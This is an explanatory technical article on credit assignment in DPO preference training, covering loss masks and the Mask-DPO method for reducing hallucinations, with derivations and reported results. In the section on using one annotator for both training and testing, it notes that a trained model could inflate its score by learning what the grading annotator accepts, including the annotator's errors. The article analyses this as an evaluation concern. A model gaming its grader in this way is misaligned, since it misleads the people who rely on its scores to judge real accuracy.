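# Credit assignment when preference losses exclude parts of a response

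## Preference training, credit and loss masks

Preference training comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training shifts probability toward the better response and away from the worse one. Each judgment covers a whole response, even though parts of it may be better than others. A short biography, for example, can get the profession right and the birth year wrong. Several methods therefore leave some words or sentences out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, while the model still reads them as context. When a method leaves out an error, training still adjusts the probabilities of the words after it, as continuations of the error.

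A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, the probability of the whole response is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$. The prompt and those earlier tokens together form the prefix of $y_t$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token, and adding the terms for a sentence's tokens gives the log-probability of that sentence given its prefix. Each term depends on the whole prefix, so changing one word in the first sentence changes the terms of all later sentences, even if their wording stays the same.

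### The DPO loss

The older method of learning from comparisons first fit a separate reward model to the judgments, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to skip the reward model. They assume that each response has a hidden reward, and that the chance that a judge prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). They also keep the usual objective of the reinforcement learning stage, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model, normally the model as it was before preference training. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

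That goal has an exact solution, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so this term cancels in the difference between their rewards, which can then be computed from the two models' probabilities.

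Written token by token, the basic unit is the log-ratio:

$$a_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

With $w$ marking the chosen response (the better one) and $l$ the rejected response, the margin $m$ and the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) are

$$m = \beta\Big(\sum_t a_t^{w} - \sum_t a_t^{l}\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

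The function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ maps the margin to a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset of prompts and response pairs. When $\beta$ is small, it takes large log-ratios to produce a large margin, so the trained model can move further from the reference.

At the first training step the two models are identical, so every log-ratio and the margin $m$ are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The step then raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response, both with the weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$. This weight starts at $\beta/2$, shrinks to about $0.12\beta$ when the margin reaches 2, and approaches $\beta$ for a pair that the model ranks badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

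Training can make the chosen response less likely even though the loss pushes its probability up. The upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one act on the same parameters, and the loss depends only on the difference between the responses, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains part of this by showing that the average log-ratio over text sampled from the reference model equals minus a divergence between the two models, and so can never be positive. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses typical samples from it. Their log-ratios should then fall below zero on average once training changes the model at all.

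### One label for a whole response

Take an invented scientist, Lena Tarvik, born in 1951, and a prompt that asks who she was. A model answers in three sentences. Sentence 1 is true: "Lena Tarvik was a marine chemist." Sentence 2 is false: "She was born in 1948." Sentence 3 has three versions:

- an unrelated truth: "She studied how seawater absorbs carbon dioxide."
- an age computed from the wrong year: "She turned 32 in 1980." (She turned 29.)
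- an explicit correction: "Correction: she was born in 1951, not 1948."

Suppose the judge prefers the answer that ends in the unrelated truth to one that also gets her profession wrong. Every token in the chosen answer then gets the same coefficient in the training step, $+\beta\sigma(-m)$, including the wrong birth year, "1948", and the correct profession, "chemist". If the same answer is compared with a flawless one instead, it becomes the rejected response. Every token then gets $-\beta\sigma(-m)$, and training pushes down the correct profession along with the wrong birth year. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) observe in *GAW-PO* that a rejected response is rarely wrong throughout and often contains valid facts and correct intermediate calculations.

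*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that tokens with the same coefficient need not have the same effect. The size of a token's gradient depends on its prefix and on how probable the token already was. Dutulescu and colleagues show that, at the model's output layer, the gradient for a token of probability $p$ has size $2(1-p)$, which is 0.02 for a token at 0.99 and 1.8 for a token at 0.1. In the example, the words "She was born in" are nearly certain once they have begun, so they barely change the parameters. The digits of an obscure person's birth year have low probability and therefore large gradients, which push the model toward the wrong year when the response is the chosen one.

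Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a response made it good or bad. In reinforcement learning, the value of a prefix is the expected reward from that point onward, and the advantage of the next piece of text is how much it changes that expectation. If the reward is the share of true sentences, then after "She was born in" the tokens for 1951 have a positive advantage and those for 1948 a negative one, whether or not Sentence 1 was true. One label for the whole response cannot express this difference. The problem extends beyond DPO. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) notes that widely used reinforcement-learning methods also assign the same advantage to every token of a response. Zhang calls this crude but workable for short responses. It gets worse with length. If an AI agent makes one wrong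 tool call at turn 3 of a long task, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

There are good reasons to think DPO does some of this credit assignment on its own. Over many pairs, text that appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses should receive little net credit or blame, while recurring errors should appear mostly in rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this effect in 2024, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management, and computed $\beta a_t$ for each token. The altered tokens stood out while the rest kept comparable values, and the second error stood out even with the first one in its prefix. Response-level labels had therefore produced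 some token-level credit.

The evidence is a few coloured-in summaries, which the paper describes as qualitative. The error they show is also a favourable case, because an inflated salary contradicts the post in the prompt, and a model can learn to spot such contradictions from thousands of other posts. Lena Tarvik's birth year, by contrast, might appear in only one pair. If the chosen response in that pair happens to contain "1948", no other pair would counteract the training signal favouring it.

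### Loss masks, attention masks and deletion

A loss mask removes chosen tokens' terms from the sum. Give every token a number $k_t$ that is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it does not, and the margin becomes

$$m_{\text{mask}} = \beta\Big(\sum_t k_t^{w} a_t^{w} - \sum_t k_t^{l} a_t^{l}\Big)$$

The only change is that $k_t = 0$ throughout Sentence 2, so training does not directly push the model toward or away from "1948". The masked sentence remains in the prefix of Sentence 3, so the model still conditions on the wrong year when it predicts Sentence 3's tokens.

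An attention mask acts inside the network. In a typical language model, it determines which other positions the model can use when computing its output at each position, and the standard mask blocks all later positions. *Selective Rollout* (2026), on training AI agents, uses both an attention mask and a loss mask in one calculation. The full record of a task, including messages from the environment, passes through the model once under the standard attention mask. The loss then includes log-probabilities only at the positions the model wrote. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) uses an attention mask alone. It packs the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response into one sequence to save computation, and an extra attention mask prevents the rejected response from attending to the chosen one. Both responses still count in full toward the loss.

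Deleting Sentence 2 removes it from the training text, so the model trains on "Lena Tarvik was a marine chemist. Correction: she was born in 1951, not 1948", which contains a correction but not the error it refers to. Hiding Sentence 2 from Sentence 3 with an attention mask has much the same result. A loss mask keeps the error in the context, so if the response is the chosen one, training pushes up the probability of making that correction after that error.

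A token with a zero in the loss mask, such as "1948", can still become more or less likely during training. Saini and colleagues note that updates from the remaining tokens affect its probability through shared parameters. Working out how a mask changes the training gradient requires a separate derivation.

### Three reasons for masking

Loss masks are routine when part of the text came from a user or a tool. For ordinary fine-tuning, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises setting the loss to zero on everything outside the assistant's response, because the model needs to learn to answer questions, not to predict them. In *ReToolSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) train a model to query databases over several turns. The rows a query returns stay in the context for the next turn, but a mask excludes them from the loss. They argue that without the mask, training would reward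 memorizing the database and corrupt the learning signal with tokens the model didn't generate.

Masking retrieved documents from the loss gives a measurable but modest gain. *ZeroSearch* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using search results. The model's average score over seven test sets was 36.07 with the documents masked and 34.53 without masking. Scores rose on five of the sets and did not change on the other two. *Search-R1* (2025) also reports steadier training and better scores with retrieved text masked.

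Another reason to mask text is that it appears in both responses, and so supposedly carries little information about which is better. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes chosen and rejected chains of reasoning from a branching search, so the two often open with identical words, and it masks this shared opening. The mask doesn't change the summed loss above or its gradient, because the same token after the same prefix has the same log-ratio in both responses, and the two terms cancel exactly.

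The cancellation ends where the two responses diverge. After that point, even identical words have different prefixes, so their terms need not cancel. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *TAB-PO*, for machine-readable records where the two responses differ in only a few labels. Much of the training signal goes to brackets and field names, an effect they call gradient dilution. Saini and colleagues mask the most common token types in both responses. In a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, 69 token types make up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the token overlap within pairs.

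However, excluding shared text from the loss can make a model worse. *TD-DPO* (2026), which tries to reduce excessive agreement with the user in dialogue about autism intervention, tested a version that gave shared tokens zero weight in both responses. The NSR score (higher is better) fell from 92.31 to 87.91, and the outputs became longer and more repetitive.

The remaining reason is that a response's label can be wrong for some of its sentences, as when a chosen response contains a false sentence or a rejected response contains a true one. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) masks both kinds of sentence. It drops Sentence 2 of the Tarvik answer from the loss if the answer is the chosen response, and drops Sentence 1 but keeps Sentence 2 if the answer is the rejected one.

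The mask works the same way on a false birth year as on tool output, but the model should build only on the tool output. Search results and database rows will also be there when people use the model, whereas the false year is the model's own mistake. Training examples can be arranged so that something useful follows a mistake. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write programs for graphics processors, keeps failed attempts and compiler errors in the context but masks them so that the model does not imitate them. It computes the loss only on the final answer, which is a repair by design. The text after "She was born in 1948" might instead be a fact about seawater, an age calculated from the wrong year, or a correction. The mask on Sentence 2 is identical in all three cases, and whichever version stays in the loss trains the model on how to continue after a wrong year.

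## Masking false sentences: Mask-DPO

Gu and colleagues published Mask-DPO at ICLR in 2025. Several groups had already used DPO to make models more factual, by pairing a more factual response with a less factual one. Mask-DPO uses the same kind of pairs but masks the false sentences in the chosen response and the true ones in the rejected response.

### Building the pairs

The training set has 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics (people, places, events and things). The model to be trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes 32 answers to each question. The sampling is fairly random (temperature 0.8) because the method needs answers of different quality to the same question.

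A second model, ANAH-v2, then labels each sentence of each answer by comparing it with a reference document. An answer's score is the share of its sentences that pass. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. A filter discards the pair if the two are identical, if the chosen response has no correct sentence, or if the rejected one has no false sentence. Each remaining response therefore has at least one sentence in the loss after masking.

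The chosen answer is only the best of 32. If the model knows little about a topic, an answer with three false sentences out of five can be chosen, and the mask then removes most of it. If the chosen answer has no false sentences, the mask changes nothing on the chosen side.

### How ANAH-v2 labels a sentence

The labels derive from a dataset of about 12,000 answer sentences. Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH*, had GPT-4 check each sentence against encyclopedia articles, and people corrected the results. Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH-v2*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these labels, used it to label more answers, and retrained it on the larger set. After two rounds, the training set held about 822,000 sentences. The final model matched the human-checked label for 89.55% of test sentences, compared with 86.97% for GPT-4.

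The annotator first decides whether a sentence contains any checkable fact. If it does, the annotator extracts the relevant passages from the reference document and compares the sentence with them. Each sentence gets one of four labels: no facts, no hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable. A hallucination is plausible text that the evidence contradicts or does not support. Mask-DPO counts sentences with the first two labels as correct and those with the last two as false.

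"False" therefore includes statements that the reference document doesn't cover. When an early version of InternLM-7B answered English questions without a reference, Ji and colleagues found that 24.07% of its sentences contradicted the reference and 32.94% were unverifiable. Mask-DPO ignores unverifiable sentences in chosen responses and lowers their probability in rejected ones, though some of them may well be true.

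A sentence with no facts counts as correct, so adding "I hope this helps" improves an answer's score. Gu and colleagues print only one before-and-after example, about a Māori pendant called a hei-tiki. After training, the answer gained a closing line of this kind and a remark that the pendant's exact purpose is not well documented.

The annotator does not see the rest of the answer. Gu and colleagues' prompts for ANAH-v2 have slots for the question, the piece of the answer under review and the reference text, but none for the preceding sentences. The Mask-DPO equations also write a label as a function of one sentence and the prompt. The annotator can still check "She turned 32 in 1980", since the question names Lena Tarvik and the reference gives her birth year. But it cannot check "She left it three years later" without the earlier sentences. Ji and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to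 label sentences with unclear referents as having no facts, and Mask-DPO would count those as correct. The annotator also cannot judge "That was wrong" on its own, because whether it is a good correction depends on the sentence before it.

### The masked loss

Let $A_i$ be the sum of the log-ratios $a_t$ over the tokens of sentence $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the annotator labels that sentence false and 0 if it labels it correct. The margin is then

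$$m_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = \beta\Big(\sum_i (1-h_i^{w})\,A_i^{w} - \sum_j h_j^{l}\,A_j^{l}\Big)$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m_{\text{Mask-DPO}})$, averaged over pairs as in DPO. The first sum keeps only correct sentences of the chosen response, and the second keeps only false sentences of the rejected one. Masked sentences stay in the prefixes of later ones.

Mask-DPO gives each sentence a single label, even if the sentence mixes correct and incorrect facts. Suppose "Lena Tarvik, a marine chemist, was born in 1948" gives the right profession but the wrong year. The loss excludes the whole sentence if it appears in a chosen response, and penalizes the correct profession along with the wrong year if it appears in a rejected one.

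### Results on unseen topics

Gu and colleagues tested the trained model on 177 questions about topics that do not occur in the training set. For comparison, they also trained a model with plain DPO on the same kind of pairs. The table gives total sentence counts over the test set, the share of sentences that ANAH-v2 labelled correct, and the result on a separate measure, FactScore.

| Model | Correct sentences | False sentences | Correct by ANAH-v2 | FactScore |
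|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 | 476 | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| DPO | 446.6 | 206 | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.53% | 25.56% |

On the ANAH-v2 measure, plain DPO improved the score by about 19 points, and the mask added another 9. Plain DPO removed more than half of the false sentences but lost a few correct ones, while Mask-DPO removed two-thirds of the false sentences and added correct ones. Both methods shortened the answers, from an average of 5.3 sentences to 3.7 with DPO and 4.0 with Mask-DPO.

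The results for the trained models are averages over five repetitions, but the paper doesn't report their spread. For these results, the models always picked the most likely next token. When they instead sampled from the 40 most likely tokens, Mask-DPO scored 70.67% and the untrained model 47.79%, a gain of about 23 points instead of 28.

FactScore works at the level of claims. It splits a text into claims and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. By this measure the mask's advantage over plain DPO is only 2.13 points. It shrinks further if one divides the average number of correct claims per answer by the average total, which gives 23.1% for DPO and 24.1% for Mask-DPO. (The published percentages differ from these ratios, probably because they average the share for each answer.)

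The two measures also give surprisingly different results. After Mask-DPO, 77.53% of sentences pass ANAH-v2, but only about a quarter of claims are supported under FactScore. ANAH-v2 is supposed to pass a sentence only if it agrees completely with the reference, so an answer with mostly passing sentences should also have mostly supported claims. Sentences without facts explain part of the gap, because they raise the share of passing sentences but add no claims. FactScore may also contribute. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that its procedure for extracting claims was made for biographies and does not suit other subjects, and most questions in this test set are probably not requests for biographies.

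FactScore also has weaknesses on biographies. It counts any supported claim, even if it doesn't answer the question, and it counts a true claim as false if there is no evidence for it. The choice of evidence can matter more than the training method. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore, a related measure that checks claims against web searches, and then rechecked the biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

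### Fewer claims per biography

In the other test, the model wrote 183 biographies, a task that was not in the training data. Its FactScore rose with training from 30.29% to 39.39%, close to the 40.47% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times larger. The number of correct claims per biography fell from 16.83 to 12.16, while incorrect claims fell from 31.57 to 15.24. The larger model's biographies averaged 23.58 correct claims, nearly twice as many as the trained model's.

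Shortening alone doesn't explain the better percentage. The average biography went from 48.4 claims to 27.4, and cutting the original biographies to that length at random would have left about 9.5 correct claims and 17.9 incorrect ones. Mask-DPO's biographies had more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones than that, so the model became more selective about which claims to make. A reader who can't check anything probably prefers the shorter biography, but one who wants leads to follow up may not.

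This kind of training tends to shorten answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) explains that more factual answers tend to be shorter because they lack the false statements, and that DPO therefore leads the model to produce much shorter answers. The paper's DPO baseline only uses pairs whose lengths differ by at most 10%. Mask-DPO's filters do not include a length limit.

The mask's contribution on biographies is also unclear, because Gu and colleagues did not report plain DPO on this test. The nearest comparison is FactTune, an earlier method that uses plain DPO on pairs ranked by FactScore. It reached 37.97%, with 15.93 correct and 23.97 incorrect claims per biography.

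### Where the training answers come from

Several other choices affected the result as much as the mask did. Each score below is the share of sentences that ANAH-v2 labeled correct in answers to the 177 questions.

| Training setup | Correct sentences |
|---|---|
| Mask-DPO as designed | 77.53% |
| No mask (plain DPO) | 68.44% |
| Mask, one question per topic instead of three | 69.03% |
| Mask, answers sampled at temperature 0.25 | 65.30% |
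| Mask, answers written by another model | 59.43% |
| Mask, chosen answers written with a reference document | 39.43% |

Mask-DPO trained on answers from another model, InternLM2-7B, did worse than plain DPO trained on answers sampled from the model itself (on-policy data). Using on-policy data therefore helped more than masking the false sentences. One plausible reason is that on-policy rejected responses contain errors the model makes. Sampling at a low temperature also hurt performance more than removing the mask, presumably because the 32 answers were too alike to give a useful contrast.

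In the last row, which has the oddest result, the model saw a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. This should have made the chosen answers more accurate, but the model did worse after training on them than before any training. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts is the cause. The trained model wrote 877 correct sentences and 1,347 false ones, more than 12 sentences per answer in total. It seems to have learned to write the detailed answers that a document makes possible, and to make up the details when it had no document.

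A similar problem appears with medical images. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used expert-written reference answers as chosen responses and the model's own answers as rejected ones. DPO taught the model to copy the length of the references without improving its medical accuracy. A truth mask does not prevent this, because the correct sentences left in the loss still differ in style from the rejected ones.

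The mask seems to make better use of limited data. Trained on a third of the pairs, with one question per topic, Mask-DPO slightly outscored plain DPO trained on all of them. Covering more topics helped more than asking more questions about each. Mask-DPO scored lower, at 65.04%, when it was trained on three questions for each of a third of the topics.

The temperature experiments also give a rough idea of how noisy the sentence counts are. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.75 barely changed the percentage (76.02%) but raised the total number of sentences from 709 to 952. Since such a small change can increase the total by a third, the mask producing 101 more correct sentences than plain DPO is only weak evidence of an effect.

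### One annotator for training and testing

ANAH-v2 selects the pairs, determines the mask and grades the main test. The trained model could therefore improve its score by learning what ANAH-v2 accepts, including any errors ANAH-v2 makes. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and added FactScore because of it.

Mask-DPO also argues that the problem is small. FactTune and the plain DPO baseline use the same loss, but FactTune selects pairs with FactScore and the baseline selects them with ANAH-v2. If each method had only learned to score well on its own grader, FactTune should have the higher FactScore. It scored 22.67%, while the baseline scored 23.43%. This is reasonable evidence that ANAH-v2 picks better pairs, though the difference is less than a percentage point.

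The argument is weaker for the mask itself. Plain DPO uses only the annotator's ranking of whole answers, while Mask-DPO also uses a verdict on each sentence, and the main test is scored with the same kind of verdict. Comparing the two under ANAH-v2 therefore favours Mask-DPO. The 2.13-point difference under FactScore is the fairer estimate of what the mask adds, despite that measure's flaws.

In another experiment, ANAH-v2 picked the best of several answers at test time. The best of 32 answers from the untrained model scored 76.30%, about as high as a single answer from the trained one. Training may therefore have taught the model to write on its first attempt the sort of answer that the annotator would otherwise have had to select. Gu and colleagues go further and conclude that training changed the model's internal knowledge, because the trained model still scored higher when the annotator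 chose from 256 answers (94.09% against 80.98%). But a tendency to write short, cautious answers could produce the same pattern, since it is easier to write four acceptable sentences than five.

Training had mixed effects on other abilities. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.72% to 47.68%, and scores on two programming tests fell slightly. Scores on grade-school arithmetic problems and graduate-level science questions rose.

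### Later tests of related methods

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, and none reproduced in full. They also trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used for Mask-DPO, and found almost no significant improvement over the original model on a common set of tests. Mask-DPO was not one of the five, but two of them are similar to it. FactAlign also trains on sentence-level labels, and 34.3% of the claims in its biographies were supported, compared with 35.1% for the original model. FLAME, which ranks whole answers by factuality and applies DPO, reached 33.8%. On their own questions, Gu and colleagues had measured 62.96% for FLAME, almost 14 points above the original model.

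The two results for FLAME do not contradict each other, because they come from different training data and graders, and Amatya and colleagues used smaller training budgets than the original papers. The results are still a reason to be careful with large gains on the ANAH questions. VeriScore might also miss some real gains. In an audit of 300 claims, its verdicts were correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, counting the cases where two human checkers agreed.

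Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues tested a loss they call Mask-DPO on two models that answer questions about medical images and write X-ray reports. Its average score was 61.52 on the first model, compared with 64.46 for plain DPO, and 66.12 on the second, compared with 62.73. They describe the method as keeping the tokens that differ between the two responses, not as selecting sentences by whether they are true. Their results are mainly a warning about training on very few tokens. On the first model, the score for X-ray reports was 58.42 with the masked loss alone and 80.70 after they added a penalty, on every token, for drifting from the reference model.

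*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) objects that Mask-DPO needs fine-grained annotation and makes training more expensive. It proposes a version of DPO that needs only one factuality label per response.

### Untested parts of the method

Gu and colleagues compared masking both responses with masking neither. They did not test masking only one, so it is unknown whether the benefit comes from no longer rewarding false sentences in the chosen response or no longer penalizing true ones in the rejected response. In one run described in the appendix, they fine-tuned the base Llama-3.1-8B model on the chosen responses, apparently with the false sentences included, and then applied Mask-DPO. It scored 76.67%, nearly the same as in the main experiment. Imitating the errors in chosen responses may therefore do little lasting damage, although this run also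 started from a different model.

Mask-DPO did not test labels finer than a sentence. Its loss does not require whole sentences, and the researchers expect labels for clauses or phrases to work better, but they knew of no annotator that could supply them.

No experiment inserted a false sentence into an answer and measured the accuracy of what followed, which is the most important gap for masked text. Every test graded answers the model wrote from the beginning. A model that makes fewer early errors will score higher on such a test even if it is no better at continuing accurately after an error than it was before training.

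Among the English answers in ANAH, Ji and colleagues found that 58.51% of sentences were hallucinated when an earlier sentence was, compared with 14.61% otherwise. They interpret this as errors building on each other, but the data don't settle that. The figures appear to combine answers that GPT-3.5 wrote with a reference document, where about 9% of sentences were hallucinated, and answers that InternLM-7B wrote without one, where 57% were. An answer that already contains an error most likely came from InternLM-7B, so its next sentence would have roughly a 57% chance of being false even if the earlier error had no influence.

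## What a masked preference loss optimizes

A loss mask removes the masked sentences' own gradients from a DPO update. It also changes the size of the gradients on the remaining sentences, because that size depends on the margin, which no longer includes the masked sentences' terms.

### The masked gradient

Split the margin of a pair into a part $k$ from the kept text and a part $h$ from the masked text, so that $m = k + h$. (Without subscripts, these letters describe the pair as a whole. They are not the mask's zeros and ones or the annotator's labels.) The derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(-m)$, so a training step on the full DPO loss moves the parameters in the direction

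$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \sigma(-k-h)\,\nabla(k+h)$$

The masked loss is $-\log\sigma(k)$, and the same rule gives

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sigma(-k)\,\nabla k$$

Saini and colleagues state this change for their mask on frequent tokens, but it holds for any mask that does not depend on the model's parameters. The reference probabilities are constants, so $\nabla k$ is the sum of $+\beta$ times the gradient of the trained model's log-probability for each kept chosen sentence and $-\beta$ times the same gradient for each kept rejected sentence.

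In an example with $\beta = 1$, the chosen response has three sentences with log-ratios of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the second is false. The rejected response has a true sentence with a log-ratio of 0.3 and a false one with 0.1. The full margin is $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. Masking the false chosen sentence and the true rejected one leaves $k = 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, so the multiplier rises from $\sigma(-0.4) = 0.401$ to $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.450$.

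| Sentence | Log-ratio | Push under DPO | Push under the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen 1, true | 0.2 | +0.401 | +0.450 |
| Chosen 2, false | 0.5 | +0.401 | 0 |
| Chosen 3, true | 0.1 | +0.401 | +0.450 |
| Rejected 1, true | 0.3 | −0.401 | 0 |
| Rejected 2, false | 0.1 | −0.401 | −0.450 |

Masking strengthens the update on the three kept sentences by about 12%. In plain DPO, the text that is now masked added 0.2 to the margin, and a larger margin makes the update smaller.

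The mask can also lower the multiplier. Suppose the false chosen sentence had a log-ratio of −0.5. Then $h$ would be −0.8 and the full margin −0.6, and the mask would reduce the multiplier from 0.646 to 0.450. If the model ranks a pair wrongly mostly because of the masked text, the pair gets a smaller update than it would under DPO. At the first training step, both multipliers are one half.

Masking also leaves fewer tokens to produce the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 requires a total log-ratio difference of 20, which averages 0.1 per token if 200 tokens count and 0.2 if the mask removes half of them. If training runs until the margins reach a given size, it therefore has to change the probabilities of the kept tokens more. Training for a fixed number of steps limits this effect.

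Masking doesn't change the preference label. DPO fits $\sigma(m)$ to the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response, and the masked loss fits $\sigma(k)$ to the same probability, even though the judge compared whole responses. In Mask-DPO, false sentences in a chosen response lowered its score when the annotator ranked the answers, so the masked loss fits the kept sentences to a ranking that partly depended on the masked ones.

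### Advantages over part of a response

What the mask leaves out is easier to see in the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, which treats every token as a separate decision with its own reward. For a model that is optimal for those rewards, they derive

$$\beta a_t = r_t + V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$, and $V$ is the value of a prefix if the optimal model writes the rest, minus the penalty for drifting from the reference. The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which is its own reward plus the change in value.

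Adding up the tokens of sentence $i$ cancels the values inside the sentence. With $V_i$ for the value after sentence $i$ and $V_0$ for the value of the prompt alone,

$$\beta A_i = r_i + V_i - V_{i-1}$$

The remaining values also cancel over a whole response. Each intermediate $V_i$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the value at the end of the text is zero, so the sum is $R - V_0$, where $R$ is the total reward. Both responses share a prompt, so $V_0$ cancels in the margin, which leaves $R^w - R^l$, the difference the judge is supposed to respond to.

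Rafailov and colleagues do not discuss masks, but their equation shows what one does. If a mask removes sentence $j$, the rest of the response sums to

$$\beta\sum_{i \ne j} A_i = (R - V_0) - (r_j + V_j - V_{j-1})$$

The mask is meant to drop $r_j$, the sentence's own reward, but it also drops $V_j - V_{j-1}$, which includes any harm the sentence does to later text. The masked loss doesn't assign that harm to any other sentence, because the advantage of sentence $j+1$ is measured from $V_j$, which already reflects the harm.

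The Tarvik biography illustrates this, with invented numbers. Let $\beta = 1$, and let a true sentence earn 1 and a false one 0. The value of what remains is 2.4 at the prompt and 1.6 after a true first sentence. After the second sentence, it is 0.8 if the birth year is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. The wrong year lowers the value because the model may go on to compute an age from it.

| Truth of the three sentences | Advantages | Full sum | Sum with false sentences masked |
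|---|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| true, false, true | 0.2, −1.1, 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| true, false, false | 0.2, −1.1, −0.5 | −1.4 | 0.2 |

The full sums differ by exactly 1 for each additional true sentence. The masked sum, however, is higher for the answer with the wrong birth year than for the flawless one. The third sentence of the answer with the error has an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0.2, because a true sentence is less expected after an error, and the mask has removed the error's own advantage of −1.1. The model is therefore rewarded for recovering from the error without being penalized for making it.

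This reversal depends on the error affecting later text. If the value were 0.8 after either birth year, the third sentence would have an advantage of 0.2 in both answers, and the flawed answer's masked sum would be 0.4. The mask would then remove only the penalty for the false sentence itself, which is presumably what its designers intended. How much errors lower the quality of later text is an empirical question.

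The derivation assumes that the log-ratios come from a model that is optimal for the rewards, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to summed rewards. The theorem also requires both responses to start from the same prompt and run to the end of the text. Whole responses meet this requirement, but the pieces that a mask leaves usually start or stop in the middle. So even a model with ideal log-ratios would not in general minimize the masked loss, and further training would move its log-ratios away from the ideal.

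The equation describes the end of an ideal training run and is much less informative about a single step. In a single pair, "1948" has a negative advantage, so its probability should go down. Plain DPO pushes it up because it is in the chosen response, while the mask removes the push. The mask is therefore closer to the right direction for that sentence, despite what it leaves out.

The token rewards are not unique. Adding any function of the next prefix and subtracting the same function of the current one changes the token rewards but not the optimal model or the preferences. In the example, this could divide the penalty for the wrong birth year differently between the falsehood itself and the damage to later text, but the total advantage, which the mask removes, would still be −1.1.

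The same kind of leftover term appears when a loss gives tokens unequal weights. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) acknowledges that the value terms for individual positions then no longer cancel between the two responses, because the responses have different prefixes once they diverge. The paper therefore calls its loss an approximation and notes that other token-level methods rely on similar approximations. It limits the leftover term by making the weights in each response average to one.

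### Tool outputs and the model's own errors

In one setting, a loss mask follows exactly from the theory. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. In each round, the model writes reasoning and code, the interpreter runs the code, and the output is added to the context for the next round. Their version of DPO includes only the text the model wrote. The training objective treats the interpreter as fixed, so the model can make an output more likely only by writing different code.

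Summing the advantages of the model's own turns gives the total reward minus the value of the prompt and minus one further term:

$$C = \sum_h \big(V(\text{prefix after output } h) - \mathbb{E}\,[V(\text{prefix after output } h)]\big)$$

The expectation is over the outputs that the same code could have produced, so $C$ measures how much better or worse the outputs turned out than expected from the code. An interpreter normally gives the same output every time it runs the same code, in which case $C$ is zero and masking the output loses nothing. If buggy code leads to an error message that derails the solution, the code's advantage already includes those consequences, so the code still gets the blame.

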